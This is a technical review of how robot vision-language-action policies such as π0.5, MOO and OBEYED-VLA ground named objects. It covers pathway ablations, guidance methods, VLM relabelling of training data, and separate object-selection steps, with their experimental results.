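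In PaliGemma, the VLM on which all three π policies are built, attention shifts to whichever object the instruction names. This still happens in π0.5. Averaged over nine objects, the patches showing an object got 6.4 times the average attention when the instruction named that object, and 1.3 times when it named another one in the scene. In the four other policies measured, the patches showing the named object got between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average. π0 and π0-FAST had already lost the pattern before fine-tuning on LIBERO, so they lost it during their earlier robot training.

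The policy may attend to an object without acting on what it has found, so the researchers blocked parts of the network to test whether it does. In π0.5, an instruction can influence the movement by two routes. On the grounding pathway, information from the instruction passes into the image patches and from there to the part that generates actions. On the direct pathway, it passes straight from the instruction to that part. The table shows the results of blocking each route in 200 attempts with swapped items.

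| Blocked route | Gripper first closed on the moved item | Closed at its old place | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding pathway | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct pathway | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The first column starts at 29 rather than 42 because it leaves out two of the five tasks. In those two, the item had been moved to where another task's item usually stands, so the robot could have grasped it just because it had learned to reach for that spot. The last column includes both tasks, so completed tasks can outnumber correct grasps.

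The grounding pathway accounts for every correct grasp, so π0.5 does use its ability to find the named item. But the direct pathway pulls the arm back to the old place and usually determines where it goes. In the original scenes, π0.5 found the item in 199 of 200 attempts even without the direct pathway. Both pathways led to the same spot during training, so there was no mismatch to correct by weakening the direct one.

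A further test confirmed that an instruction on the direct pathway can send the gripper to an item's old place. The robot was to fetch the orange juice, but the researchers fed another item's instruction into the direct pathway only. In 16 of 50 attempts, the gripper closed at that other item's old place, compared with none when the direct pathway carried the orange juice instruction or was blocked. The two pathways are not perfectly separate, however, because the words on the direct pathway already contain information from the image.

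Blocking either route in π0 produced no correct grasps, which fits its weak attention to named objects. π0 and π0.5 make nearly the same mistake, but π0 seems unable to find the moved item by name, while π0.5 finds it but usually goes elsewhere.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) traced the influence of familiar scenes to the early layers of the models it examined, where visual cues that had accompanied a task in training pulled the signals for the action towards that task. Some models corrected this in later layers, and others did not.

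### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

If a policy can already find the object, an engineer may be able to correct its choice without retraining it. π0.5 generates each stretch of movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in ten steps. Let *v* be the adjustment it would normally make. Zhang and colleagues compute *v* again with the grounding pathway blocked and once more with the direct pathway blocked. Subtracting each result from *v* gives the contribution of that pathway, *v*_g for grounding and *v*_d for the direct route. The robot then uses

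*v* + *a*·*v*_g − *b*·*v*_d

where *a* and *b* are weights. They set *a* to 5, which amplifies the pull towards the object, and *b* to 1, which removes the direct pathway's contribution. They call this Pathway-Separated Guidance. It needs no training and no information about where the object is.

On all ten Object tasks with swapped items, the share of attempts in which the gripper first closed on the right item rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. For the milk, correct grasps rose from 0 to 46 out of 50. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%, and each round of computation took about 50% longer. The researchers had chosen the weights partly on the same tasks. On attempts that shared neither task nor starting state with that selection, success rose less, from 13.9% to 28.2%.

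Fang and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler correction, Counterfactual Action Guidance. It compares the movement that a policy predicts with the instruction, *a*_with, and the one it predicts without, *a*_without, and exaggerates the difference:

*a*_without + ω(*a*_with − *a*_without)

Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary policy. Setting ω = 1.5, the value used for π0.5, gives the instruction one and a half times its normal effect. On LIBERO-CF, this raised the share of attempts in which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%, or to 46.3% when a separately trained policy without language supplied the second prediction. The success rate rose from 13.2% to 16.8% in the first case and 21.7% in the second.

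This correction suits a scene shortcut, where the instruction has too little influence. It can backfire with an instruction shortcut, because it also strengthens the link between the phrase and the object's old place. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on the swapped items, success stayed at 16.4%. For the alphabet soup, correct grasps fell from 21 to 5 of 50, and most of the other grasps landed on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. Success on the original tasks dropped to 87.7%.

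On three LIBERO-CF suites, the method with separate pathways completed 18.2% of requests and the one without them completed 17.9%, both up from 12.3%. Separating the pathways therefore helps mainly when objects have moved.

Guo and colleagues also tried exaggerating the difference between a model's predictions with and without the instruction. When they did this with a π0.5 model trained in scenes with many tasks, its intent score on familiar requests fell from 94% to 44%. They suggest that when a scene allows many tasks, the prediction without the instruction is a guess among them, so the difference is mostly noise.

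Both methods can only amplify what a policy has already learned. With the same guidance that helped π0.5, π0 made a correct grasp in 6 of 500 attempts and completed the task in none.

### Telling a shortcut from merging

People tend to keep similar things together, so a toy bus may end up where the fire engine used to be. A robot that returns to the old place will then take the bus, but so might a robot that doesn't distinguish between vehicles. Two trials with the banana can tell these explanations apart. Suppose all the demonstrations on this tray ended at the fire engine, and the robot learned to fetch the banana on another tray, where it was in the same place as on this one.

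| What the robot learned | Asked for the fire engine, with the banana in its old place | Asked for the banana, with everything in its usual place |
|---|---|---|
| To treat vehicles as interchangeable | Takes a vehicle | Takes the banana |
| A scene shortcut | Takes the banana | Takes the fire engine |
| An instruction shortcut | Takes the banana | Takes the banana |

The clearest evidence that a robot could tell objects apart but did not act on the difference comes from changes made without retraining it. Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled π0.5's correct grasps, and guidance raised them further. With these changes, it found items such as soup, butter and milk, which are all groceries but differ from each other more than two kinds of toy vehicle do.

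An experiment by Fang and colleagues on a real robot comes closer to kinds within one category. It used Coke, Sprite and Fanta in containers of the same shape. π0.5 learned from 20 demonstrations with one drink and one with each of the other two. When asked for one of those two, it sometimes went for the wrong drink. With Counterfactual Action Guidance, it touched the right one in every trial. The guidance used a second policy that had no access to language, so the knowledge of which drink was which must have come from π0.5 itself. However, the drinks also differ in colour, and there were only ten trials for each.

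The groceries also include a possible case of real merging. Guidance made almost no difference for salad dressing, barbecue sauce, ketchup and tomato sauce, the four most similar of the ten swapped items. Of these four, only the barbecue sauce was included in the attention comparison, and its own name drew less attention to the right patches than at least one other item's name did. A version of π0.5 with further training found the barbecue sauce, salad dressing and tomato sauce in at least 98% of attempts, so the images contain enough information to locate them.

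Other explanations are possible for these four items. The ketchup had moved further than any other item. In a separate set of scenes, π0.5 with guidance found the tomato sauce every time at two places about 25 cm from its usual one. Zhang and colleagues did not report the count that would show merging, which is how often the robot mistook one sauce for another when neither stood in a familiar place.

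## Training data with finer names and contrasting requests

Guidance at run time can only amplify a distinction that a policy has already learned. Teaching a new one, such as the difference between a fire engine and a bus, requires training data with names as specific as the ones people will use. Some scenes must also contain both vehicles, so that each name calls for a different movement. Most collections have too little of either. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) cites an audit of robot training data in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were unique.

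New demonstrations are expensive, so researchers often begin with relabelling, which means writing new descriptions for recorded behaviour after the fact.

### Food or toy

Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, had a VLM relabel the behaviour of a simulated agent in a virtual house. They first trained the agent to imitate people, leaving out every episode that mentioned a word they planned to teach. The agent could then lift things without knowing their names. The rest of the procedure had four steps:

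1. The agent received the instruction "Lift an object" about 10,000 times in a room with ten objects, and lifted one of them.
2. Flamingo, a VLM with 80 billion parameters, answered a question about the last image of each episode, which usually showed the object in the agent's grip.
3. Software turned the answer into an instruction, such as "Lift a toy", and attached it to the recording.
4. The agent trained on the last five seconds of each relabelled recording, and the researchers tested it on new requests.

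In one experiment, five of the objects were food (a pear, a banana, a carrot, a lemon and grapes) and five were toys (a plane, a train, a car, a robot and dice). The researchers asked Flamingo, "Is this food or a toy?" It answered simply that the object was a toy in 87% of the recordings, and that it was food in only 33 of 10,002. Most of its other answers were "both". These answers were reasonable, because the food in the virtual house looked like toy food, but they didn't separate the food from the toys as the researchers wanted.

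The researchers then added three example pictures, labeled with the right answers, to the prompt for each object they included. The table shows how often the agent lifted the right sort of object after training on the resulting labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Examples in Flamingo's prompt | Agent's success, % |
|---|---|
| Agent before retraining | 46.0 |
| None | 60.8 |
| Carrot and robot | 73.3 |
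| Carrot, lemon, robot and dice | 82.8 |
| All ten objects | 84.7 |

Examples of two foods and two toys worked almost as well as examples of every object, so Flamingo extended the distinction to the other six objects without examples of them.

"Food" and "toy" are broad categories, but another experiment taught basic-level names for ten objects, including some furniture, vehicles and fruit. After training on labels from Flamingo's answers to the open question "What is this object?", the agent's success rose from 7.1% to 64.4%, compared with 97.9% after training on perfect labels. The set includes a banana and a pear, so a VLM's labels can teach at least some kinds within one category. The success rates don't show how often the agent mistook one fruit for the other.

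The question used to relabel recordings determines what the agent learns from them. In a test with five objects in five colours, the researchers relabelled the same recordings twice, once by asking what the object was and once by asking what colour it was. The agent trained on the object labels followed names 83.0% of the time, and the agent trained on the colour labels followed colours 80.6% of the time.

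### The relabeller's own categories

Sumers and colleagues also invented a person, John Doe, and taught the agent to lift things he liked or hated. In one version, he liked food and disliked toys. In the other, he liked some objects from each category (robots, planes, carrots, lemons and bananas) and disliked the rest (cars, dice, trains, grapes and pears). Flamingo received examples for all ten objects and a sentence stating what he liked, then answered "Would John Doe like this?" about each recording. The agent succeeded 76.7% of the time when the preferences followed the categories and 64.2% when they did not.

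Flamingo's labels for the toys suggest why the second version was harder.

| Toy | Correct labels, preferences follow categories, % | Correct labels, preferences cut across, % |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | 85 | 85 |
| Car | 91 | 46 |
| Train | 87 | 59 |
| Robot | 96 | 70 |
| Dice | 97 | 94 |

In the second version, John Doe liked planes but not cars or trains. The labels for planes stayed as accurate as before, but those for cars and trains became much less accurate. Flamingo, the relabeller, may itself have merged the categories by extending his liking for planes to cars and trains. The agent then trained on those labels.

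A relabeller passes its own categories on to the robot, though examples can shift them. Examples shifted the line between food and toys almost completely, but the arbitrary preferences only in part. A similar problem could affect fire engines. In the naming study by Sawyer and colleagues, small VLMs used basic-level words in more than half of their descriptions, so an open question might often yield "truck". Listing the specific names in the question or showing an example of each is safer. The picture collection *Ground-V* (2025) includes labels at more than one level, such as "elephant" and "African Bush Elephant", and people check that the narrower one fits. It is used to train models to outline objects, not to control robots.

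### Wrong names and vague names

More accurate labels can train a worse agent. When Sumers and colleagues added 32 examples to the prompt for the ten basic-level names, the share of labels containing the right name rose from 54.7% to 77.2%, but the agent's success rate fell from 64.4% to 52.9%. Without the examples, Flamingo's labeling mistakes were often irrelevant answers such as "a cube", which never appeared in requests to the agent. With them, Flamingo guessed one of the ten names when uncertain, and a wrong guess trained the agent to lift the wrong object.

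Precision is therefore the most important measure. For the name "fire engine", it is the share *p* of recordings with that label that really end at a fire engine. A policy that copies its data exactly will take the fire engine with probability *p* when asked for it. If the recordings are labelled only "vehicle" and the tray holds *k* equally common vehicles, the probability is 1/*k*. By this reasoning, specific names with some errors are better than correct but vague ones whenever *p* is greater than 1/*k*, which is one in three for three vehicles.

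Real training can produce worse results than this, as it did for the agent with 52.9% success. Consistent errors also do more harm than the average suggests. If a VLM labels every fire engine a bus, the robot learns to bring a fire engine when someone asks for the bus, a mistake it would not learn from the label "vehicle".

When Sumers and colleagues discarded the half of the labels in which Flamingo was least confident, the agent trained with examples in the prompt improved from 52.9% to 78.6%. A relabeller could also use the broader name "truck" when its confidence is low, which would keep the recording without teaching a false distinction.

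Newer VLMs still misidentify objects in recordings of robots. In *FineVLA* (2026), Hu, Huang and colleagues tested five general models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on robot videos. The models correctly answered between 47% and 67% of the questions about which object the robot was handling. Some of these questions are harder than telling a bus from a fire engine because they involve objects that look alike, such as two white pieces of food. After Hu and colleagues fine-tuned one of the models on about 47,000 descriptions that people had checked, its score on the object questions rose from 47% to 64%, still below the best general model's 67%. People therefore still need to check the object names, at least when objects look alike.

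### Several requests for the same picture

Better names help little if the camera image already predicts the movement. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding counterfactual instructions to existing recordings of mobile robots. Gemini 2.5 Pro first describes what the robot did. At points where the robot could have done something else, Gemini proposes another request, such as "turn right at the orange table", and a matching simple command, such as "turn right". A small policy trained only on simple commands then generates the first few steps of the new movement. As a result, the same image appears in training with several requests and movements.

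To justify this, Glossop and colleagues derive a lower limit on how much the words contribute. With *a* for the movement, *o* for the picture, *l* for the request and *c* for the simple command,

*I*(*a*; *l* | *o*) ≥ *H*(*c* | *o*) − *H*(*c* | *l*, *o*)

The first term grows when one picture comes with many different commands, and the second shrinks when each request implies a single command. Neither term depends on how similar the named objects are, and neither does scene entropy. So if the robot should learn alternatives within the same category, the prompt has to specify them.

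For comparison, the researchers trained an otherwise identical policy on descriptions of what the robots actually did. Over 27 instructions in real buildings and a park, the policy trained with counterfactual instructions succeeded 27 percentage points more often. When told to go to an object, such as a blue garbage bin or an orange chair, it reached the object in 24 of 45 trials, compared with 7 of 45 for the comparison policy. The objects in each place belonged to different categories.

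The same method produced about 500,000 new instructions for 60,000 recordings of a robot arm. With distractors on the table, success rose from 19 to 35 of 60 trials. Without them, it rose only from 32 to 35, so the added data helped mainly where the robot had to rely on the instruction. On the three tasks that only involved picking up or reaching for a named object, success with distractors rose from 11 to 18 of 30 trials, which could be chance. The targets were a mushroom, a carrot and a frog, so these trials don't test whether the robot can tell closely related kinds apart either.

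Human judges rated only about 70% of the counterfactual labels and 60% of the other descriptions in the navigation data as fully correct. The VLM usually recognised the objects, and most errors were about how the movement related to the surroundings. The gains therefore don't show that a robot can tolerate that many wrong object names.

Hou and Zhao recorded new demonstrations instead of redescribing old ones. They devised 59 new tasks for the starting scenes of LIBERO tasks, changing the object, the destination, the description of its position or the action. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 21.4% of attempts at the new ones. Eight of the new tasks replaced a bowl with a ramekin (a small dish) or cookies, and π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 160 attempts at these. A bowl and a ramekin are almost two kinds of the same category, but π0.5 may simply have repeated the familiar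 task with the bowl.

A scripted controller then supplied about 150 demonstrations for each of 16 new tasks. Hou and Zhao fine-tuned π0.5 on different selections of the data and tested each resulting model on the new tasks included in its training data.

| Training tasks | New tasks tested | Success before, % | Success after, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | 1 | 3.75 | 90 |
| 5 new, 1 original | 5 | 0 | 28 |
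| 5 new, 40 original | The same 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 16 new | 16 | 26.2 | 6.2 |
| 16 new, 40 original | The same 16 | 26.2 | 27.5 |

The 90% doesn't measure how well the policy follows language, because a policy with a single task doesn't need any. Hou and Zhao's training set-up is a more likely explanation for the results in the other rows than their own conclusion, that current models have trouble learning from varied instructions. They used one consumer graphics card, processed eight examples at a time and adjusted only a small set of added weights, and the policy in the fourth row failed at most of the tasks it had just been trained on. In the *RoboFollow* experiments, π0.5 was trained on more tasks than theirs and still chose correctly on most familiar requests.

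### The same request in different scenes

Contrasting requests don't prevent every shortcut. If the fire engine is always on the left and the bus on the right, a robot can learn to link each name to a place, as the policies Zhang and colleagues tested had done. The data also needs to include the same request in scenes that call for different movements.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, created such scenes by mirroring or shifting simulated ones, transforming the gripper's recorded path to match, and keeping the replays that succeeded. They compared π0.5 trained with and without this data for the same number of steps. Average success rose from 36% to 59% when objects had swapped places, but only from 21% to 28% when the request changed instead.

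Part of the gain came from training on each original scene and its altered version in the same step. On three of the four LIBERO suites, this pairing added 2 to 5 points over drawing the same recordings independently.

Using more of the original demonstrations did not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues varied the amount from a quarter of the data to all of it, and success with swapped objects or changed requests stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the familiar tasks. On a real arm, they trained one policy on 400 demonstrations of a single layout and another on 400 demonstrations spread across four layouts. With objects in new positions, the first policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the second in 30, which rose to 35 when the paired training was added.

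In one experiment, mirroring scenes from front to back cut success on ordinary tasks from 94% to 24%, because the new scenes looked so much like the originals that the network could not tell which movement was right. Contrasting requests for a fire engine and a bus could do similar damage if the camera images are too small to show the difference.

### Descriptions of how to move

Instructions can become more detailed without naming objects more specifically. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) separates the part of an instruction that says what to do, including which object to use, from the part that says how, such as the path or the place to grip. *FineVLA* mostly adds detail about how. A VLM described recorded demonstrations step by step, people corrected the descriptions, and the average instruction grew from 9 words to 97.

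Hu and colleagues compared policies trained on short instructions, detailed instructions and mixtures of the two. On a real two-armed robot, an equal mixture worked best, averaging 62.7 out of 100, versus 49.9 for short instructions alone and 54.4 for detailed ones alone. These scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| What the request specified | Short instructions only | Equal mixture |
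|---|---|---|
| Colour of the pan | 22 | 40 |
| Pose of the pan | 24 | 47 |
| Direction of approach | 60 | 78 |
| Direction of rotation | 76 | 86 |
| Which arm to use | 60 | 64 |

The robot learned to follow instructions about colour and ways of moving more closely, but none of these tests required it to choose between two kinds of object. The detailed instructions covered only a selected subset of the recordings, so the selection may explain part of the gain.

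The mixture probably works better because it keeps instructions that resemble ordinary requests. Mixing levels of category may help for the same reason. Labeling the same recordings "fire engine" in some training steps and "truck" or "vehicle" in others would prepare a robot for all three requests, unless a scene labeled with a broader name contains several objects that fit and training rewards choosing only one of them.

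### Kinds that the data never contrasts

Chen and colleagues found that a robot learns only the contrasts in its training data. The data they added moved the destinations in one group of tasks, but every instruction in that group still mentioned the bowl. Before training on this data, π0.5 wrongly completed the original placement in 29 of 30 attempts when asked for a new destination. After training, it did so in 3 of 30. When asked for a different object, it picked up the bowl both before and after training.

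In Hou and Zhao's experiment, the policy trained on 16 new and 40 original tasks succeeded in 20.4% of attempts across all 59 new tasks, slightly below π0.5's rate without the extra data. This is a poor test of whether training on some tasks helps with others, because the policy had hardly learned the 16 tasks. *InstructVLA* (2025) reports some transfer between collections of recordings. Success on requests that required reasoning rose from 10% to 25% when only one of two collections had new instructions, and to 49% when both did. The added training also taught the policy to reason in words before moving, so the instructions may not account for the whole gain.

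None of these experiments trained a robot on several kinds of object in one category and then asked for another kind whose name was absent from the robot's training data. Some transfer is plausible if the underlying VLM can already match the new name to the object, because practice with buses and fire engines could train the policy to use the VLM's knowledge of vehicles in general. The bowl result suggests that this transfer won't happen if the requested object never changes during training.

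It is equally unclear how many contrasts a robot needs. Thirteen toy vehicles, for example, form 78 pairs. A tray with four of them contrasts six pairs at once, so 13 well-chosen trays cover every pair. If the four vehicles rotate through four places, and the robot is asked for each vehicle once in every arrangement, each tray needs 16 recordings and the whole set needs 208. The robot then can't work out which vehicle to grasp from the scene or from an object's usual place. Learning the movements reliably would probably take several recordings of each case. But a robot that can tell a fire engine from a bus and a pickup may not need separate training to tell a fire engine from a tram.

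Requests that mention absent objects can provide contrast without new demonstrations. *Leap-VLA* (2026) pairs existing scenes with requests that mention something missing from them, and labels the correct response as no movement. This produced 240 training episodes, but the missing objects were not chosen for their similarity to those in the scene. To counter the merging of similar objects, the data would need requests for the fire engine when the only vehicle on the tray is a bus.

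## Choosing the object in a separate step

Contrasting demonstrations can teach a policy to choose between objects, but someone has to record them, and the training may not generalize to kinds of object they leave out. Another approach is to have a separate component choose the object. It finds the named object in the camera image and marks it with a box, a point or a mask (the exact set of pixels the object covers). The policy then picks up whatever is marked, without having to identify it as a fire engine.

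TiPToP divides the work in a similar way but moves the arm with a planner, while most of the systems below keep a learned policy for the movement.

### A dot in place of a name

*Open-World Object Manipulation using Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models* (Stone, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, MOO. For the request "pick stuffed toy whale", an open-vocabulary detector draws a box around the best match in the first camera image. The system then adds a layer to the image that is 1 at the box's central pixel and 0 elsewhere. The policy receives the images, this layer and the verb "pick", but not the object's name, so it can't link the name to a familiar place on the table, as some VLAs do.

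The policy learned from about 59,000 demonstrations with 106 objects. On a real robot, with two to four distractors in each scene, it succeeded in 98% of attempts with objects from its training and 79% with new ones. A version with about a tenth of the parameters succeeded in only 54% and 50%, so a capable policy is still needed even when the object is marked. The distractors were general clutter, so the scores don't show whether MOO can tell one toy vehicle from another. That depends on the detector, which the researchers often helped by describing an object's colour, size and shape.

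MOO runs the detector only once, so if the object moves, the dot stays where it was and the policy has to find the object again from the images. A dot can also be ambiguous when two objects overlap.

### Hiding everything except the target

OBEYED-VLA goes further and removes the distractors from the policy's view. Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, describe how it works:

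1. A segmentation model outlines the objects in the images from two cameras, one at the robot's base and one on its wrist.
2. Qwen3-VL, a VLM with 8 billion parameters, lists the objects that the request involves, such as the ketchup bottle and the bin.
3. Software prints a number on each outlined object in the base camera's image, and the VLM returns the numbers of the objects on the list. This happens once, after which software tracks the chosen objects.
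4. The VLM receives cut-out pictures of those objects and a numbered image from the wrist camera, and picks out the same objects there.
5. Another model estimates depth. Software blanks out everything except the chosen objects and turns these into a depth map, which shows their shape but not their colour or printing.
6. The policy, either π0 or π0-FAST, receives the two depth maps and the request and generates the next movements. The robot carries out ten of them, then repeats the cycle from new images, without steps 2 and 3.

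A ketchup bottle may look just like a mustard bottle in a depth map. This doesn't matter if the VLM has chosen correctly, because the other bottle is no longer in the image.

Vo and colleagues recorded 250 demonstrations for each of eight grocery items, with only that item on the table next to a bin. They fine-tuned OBEYED-VLA's policy and four ordinary VLAs on these recordings. Because each request named the only item in view, a VLA could learn the task without using the name.

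The researchers tested the ordinary VLAs by putting one item on the table, such as a ketchup bottle, and asking for another, such as mustard. The robot should then pick up nothing. In a first check with ketchup, mustard, coffee and olive oil, they ran 20 attempts for every pair of requested and visible items. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 picked up the wrong item at high rates for almost every pair, often in more than 75% of attempts. They did this even when the two items were of quite different kinds, so they were probably ignoring the name rather than confusing similar sauces.

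In a larger test with 100 attempts per model, OBEYED-VLA correctly left the item alone in about 95% of attempts, π0.5 in about 40%, and the other VLAs in 10% to 15%. When the VLM finds no match, the input to OBEYED-VLA's policy presumably shows a bin but no object to put in it.

With no distractors, every model succeeded in at least 80% of attempts. With seven distractors, the ordinary VLAs fell below 10%, while OBEYED-VLA still succeeded about 80% of the time. A robot choosing at random among the eight objects would pick the right one 12.5% of the time, not counting failed grasps, so the ordinary VLAs did no better than guessing.

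The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table gives success rates in percent with π0 as the policy. In the middle column, the request identified the object by its position in a row of three, such as "the left object".

| What the policy sees | Familiar objects in clutter | Object named by position | New objects in clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full camera images | 5 | 20 | 11 |
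| Target in colour, chosen separately for each camera | 71 | 37 | 57 |
| Target as depth, chosen separately for each camera | 69 | 43 | 69 |
| Target in colour, wrist view matched to base view | 83 | 70 | 70 |
| Target as depth, wrist view matched to base view | 85 | 73 | 78 |

In cluttered scenes, most of the gain comes from hiding the distractors. Matching the wrist view to the base view matters most when the request identifies the object by position, perhaps because "left" is hard to judge from a camera on a moving wrist. Depth helps mainly with new objects.

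The comparison puts the ordinary VLAs at a disadvantage because their training never required them to choose between objects. It shows that a separate selector can make up for the lack of such choices in the training data, but it doesn't show that the selector beats a policy trained to make them. The objects include several sauces, and the new ones include a hoisin sauce bottle and a relish bottle, which are almost two kinds of object within one category. However, the success rates combine all the objects, and some pairs, such as a green and an orange coffee bag, differ in colour.

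### One person's cup

A name can't identify the target when every object on the table has the same name. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) studies requests such as "bring my cup" in scenes with several cups. This tests whether a robot can find one particular object, which is a finer distinction than finding an object of the right kind.

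The owner first supplies about five photographs of the cup. A detector then searches the scene for "cup" and returns every candidate. A vision model computes an embedding *e*ᵢ for each candidate and *z*ₖ for each photograph, and every photograph votes for the candidate it most resembles:

votes for *i* = number of photographs *k* for which cos(*e*ᵢ, *z*ₖ) is the highest

The candidate with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. Software tints the winner red in the camera image and changes the request to "bring the red cup". The policy needs no further training, because it only has to identify the object by colour, and VLAs tend to handle colour better than most other distinctions. If the tray also held a red fire engine, the software would need another tint.

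The detector can treat all cups alike without causing an error, because a separate step uses the photographs to choose among them. The same approach could find a fire engine by searching for "vehicle" and then comparing the candidates with pictures of fire engines.

In a simulated test with three objects of the same category, π0.5 chose correctly 34% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing, since "my" doesn't describe the object. Adding a written description raised the average to 45%, and the photographs and tint raised it to 62%. On a real arm, again with three objects of the same category, the method raised success from 30% to 80% when the robot only had to select the object, and from 19% to 59% when it also had to pick it up and place it.

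Lee and colleagues sorted the remaining failures by cause. The last three columns are percentages of the failures, not of all attempts.

| Test | Attempts that failed, % | Wrong object marked | Cameras marked different objects | Right object marked, movement failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Google robot, one camera | 37.6 | 13.1 | – | 86.9 |
| Simulated WidowX arm, one camera | 16.6 | 21.4 | – | 78.6 |
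| Simulated selection, three cameras | 38.4 | – | 59.2 | 40.8 |
| Real arm, three cameras | 31.9 | – | 50.9 | 49.1 |

With one camera, the system marked the wrong object in only 4% to 5% of all attempts. Most failures were unsuccessful movements, such as failed grasps, which a better selector would not prevent. With three cameras, the main problem was that the system chose separately in each view and sometimes marked different cups. If each view were independently right 90% of the time, all three would be right only 73% of the time. OBEYED-VLA reduces this problem by choosing the object in one view and matching it in the other.

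The form of the mark matters too. The WidowX arm succeeded 83.5% of the time when the object was tinted, but only 28% to 36% of the time when it was marked with points, arrows or numbers. Lee and colleagues argue that a tint identifies the object throughout the movement, whereas a point only shows where to act. Familiarity may matter as much, since this policy had never learned to follow points and MOO's had.

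### Moving the gripper to the object first

The selector can also show its choice by moving the arm. In *ManipScope*, Li and colleagues had a GPT-6 agent interpret the request and move an open gripper to the right object without grasping it. A policy called DM0.5 then took over, using the original request. The three scenes tested selection by colour, negation ("not red") and position, but not by kind of object.

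| Scene | Success, DM0.5 alone | Success after handover | Starting states with every request followed, alone | The same, after handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours | 12 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Negation | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Second from the left | 13 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The agent brought the gripper to the right object in all 80 attempts, so every remaining error arose after it handed control to DM0.5. DM0.5 still had all the objects in view and was given the same instruction it had failed to follow before. It could still move to the object it tended to choose, or fail to grasp the right one. Li and colleagues don't say how many errors were of each kind.

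Counting only the states where the robot follows every request also understates the recovery. A robot that follows each of three requests 90% of the time would follow all three in about 73% of states, close to the 7 of 10 in the colour scene.

Amplifying the effect of the instruction inside DM0.5, without the agent, left the score on the colour scene at 0 of 10. Of the two methods, only having the agent choose the object worked for this policy. The trial was small and tested one policy in simulation, and a robot would need a faster selector than this agent.

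### Coordinates in the instruction

DM0.5 could receive a location only through the position of its own gripper. Engineers can instead train a policy to accept locations as text. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, did this by relabelling BridgeData V2. They used vision models to find the objects and trace the gripper's path in each recording, then had Gemini write new commands. This increased the number of labels from about 38,000 to nearly 2 million. Some labels name the object, some describe a movement ("move left"), and others give a location in the image ("pick up the object at [x, y]").

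When a person chose the commands, the robot completed nearly all of its tasks. Commands with points or paths worked best for unfamiliar objects, which the policy could often grasp but not recognise by name. Plain movement commands worked better in tasks that depended on spatial relations.

Pointing can still fail. In one trial, a VLM gave the position of a banana and the robot went for the wrong one. The VLM detected the mistake in the next images and switched to movement commands to steer the arm right. In another trial, the robot kept confusing a hammer with a toy vegetable. A VLM limited to names could only repeat "reach for the hammer", but one with a wider choice of commands directed the arm right and up to the handle. These examples show why a selector needs some way to correct a policy that misinterprets a name, although neither involves two kinds of object in one category. The two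 bananas shared a name, and the hammer and vegetable belonged to different categories.

### Making the selector compare lookalikes

When the object is chosen in a separate step, engineers can improve that choice without changing the policy. *Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation* (He, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that image recognition errors caused about 60% of the failures examined in one simulated task. The VLM often chose the second-best match.

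Their remedy uses two prompts. The first has the VLM identify which objects in the scene are easiest to confuse with the target, explain why, and list the details that separate them. The second includes this answer and has the VLM choose the best match and give its reasons. The VLM works out the likely confusions afresh for each scene, so the prompts don't rely on a stored collection of past mistakes, despite the method's name.

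Average success over 12 tasks rose from 81.2% to 85.5% when objects appeared in new places, and from 80.2% to 84.9% when the objects were new. Failures fell by roughly a quarter in both cases. The method relies on differences in texture, colour and shape, so the tests mainly involve similar-looking objects. For two toy vehicles, a useful first answer would be that both are red and have four wheels, but only one has a ladder.

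He and colleagues also swapped the VLM while keeping the rest of the system. On the task they had examined for failures, the robot succeeded 69% of the time with LLaVA-1.5, 78% with Qwen2-VL and 92% with GPT-4o. All three models are now old, but the comparison shows how much a robot can gain from a better selector without any new demonstrations.

### Separate parts or one network

One of the main advantages of this design is that the VLM can be replaced. Another is that an engineer can see from the mask which object the system chose before the arm moves. If a robot asked for the fire engine takes the bus, the fault is in the selector if the mask covers the bus, and in the policy if it covers the fire engine. An end-to-end VLA has no such mask, and researchers have had to block pathways inside one to get the same information.

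The policy does not correct the selector's errors, however. If the selector chooses correctly with probability *d* and the policy completes the task with probability *g* when the right object is marked, overall success is about *d* × *g*. When Lee and colleagues asked a simulated robot for a particular pen holder, it moved the right one in 89% of attempts but succeeded in only 60%, which makes *g* about 0.68. Even a perfect selector would therefore have raised success only to about 68%. A selector that cannot tell fire engines from buses limits the robot's success however well it grasps. The detectors described earlier often missed differences in colour or material, so a detector alone may be a poor choice for this step.

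The system's behavior when it finds nothing also matters. OBEYED-VLA usually refuses. Lee and colleagues' system passes the unmarked image to the policy, which may then take any cup. Engineers could make the robot stop instead, because the system's failure to find a candidate is easy to detect.

Tracking the object adds another source of error. Searching again in every image can make the mark jump from one cup to another, so Lee and colleagues search once and then use a tracker, which can keep track of the right object even when it is out of sight for several seconds. In OBEYED-VLA, the segmentation model can merge objects that are close together, so the mask may include the object in front of the target.

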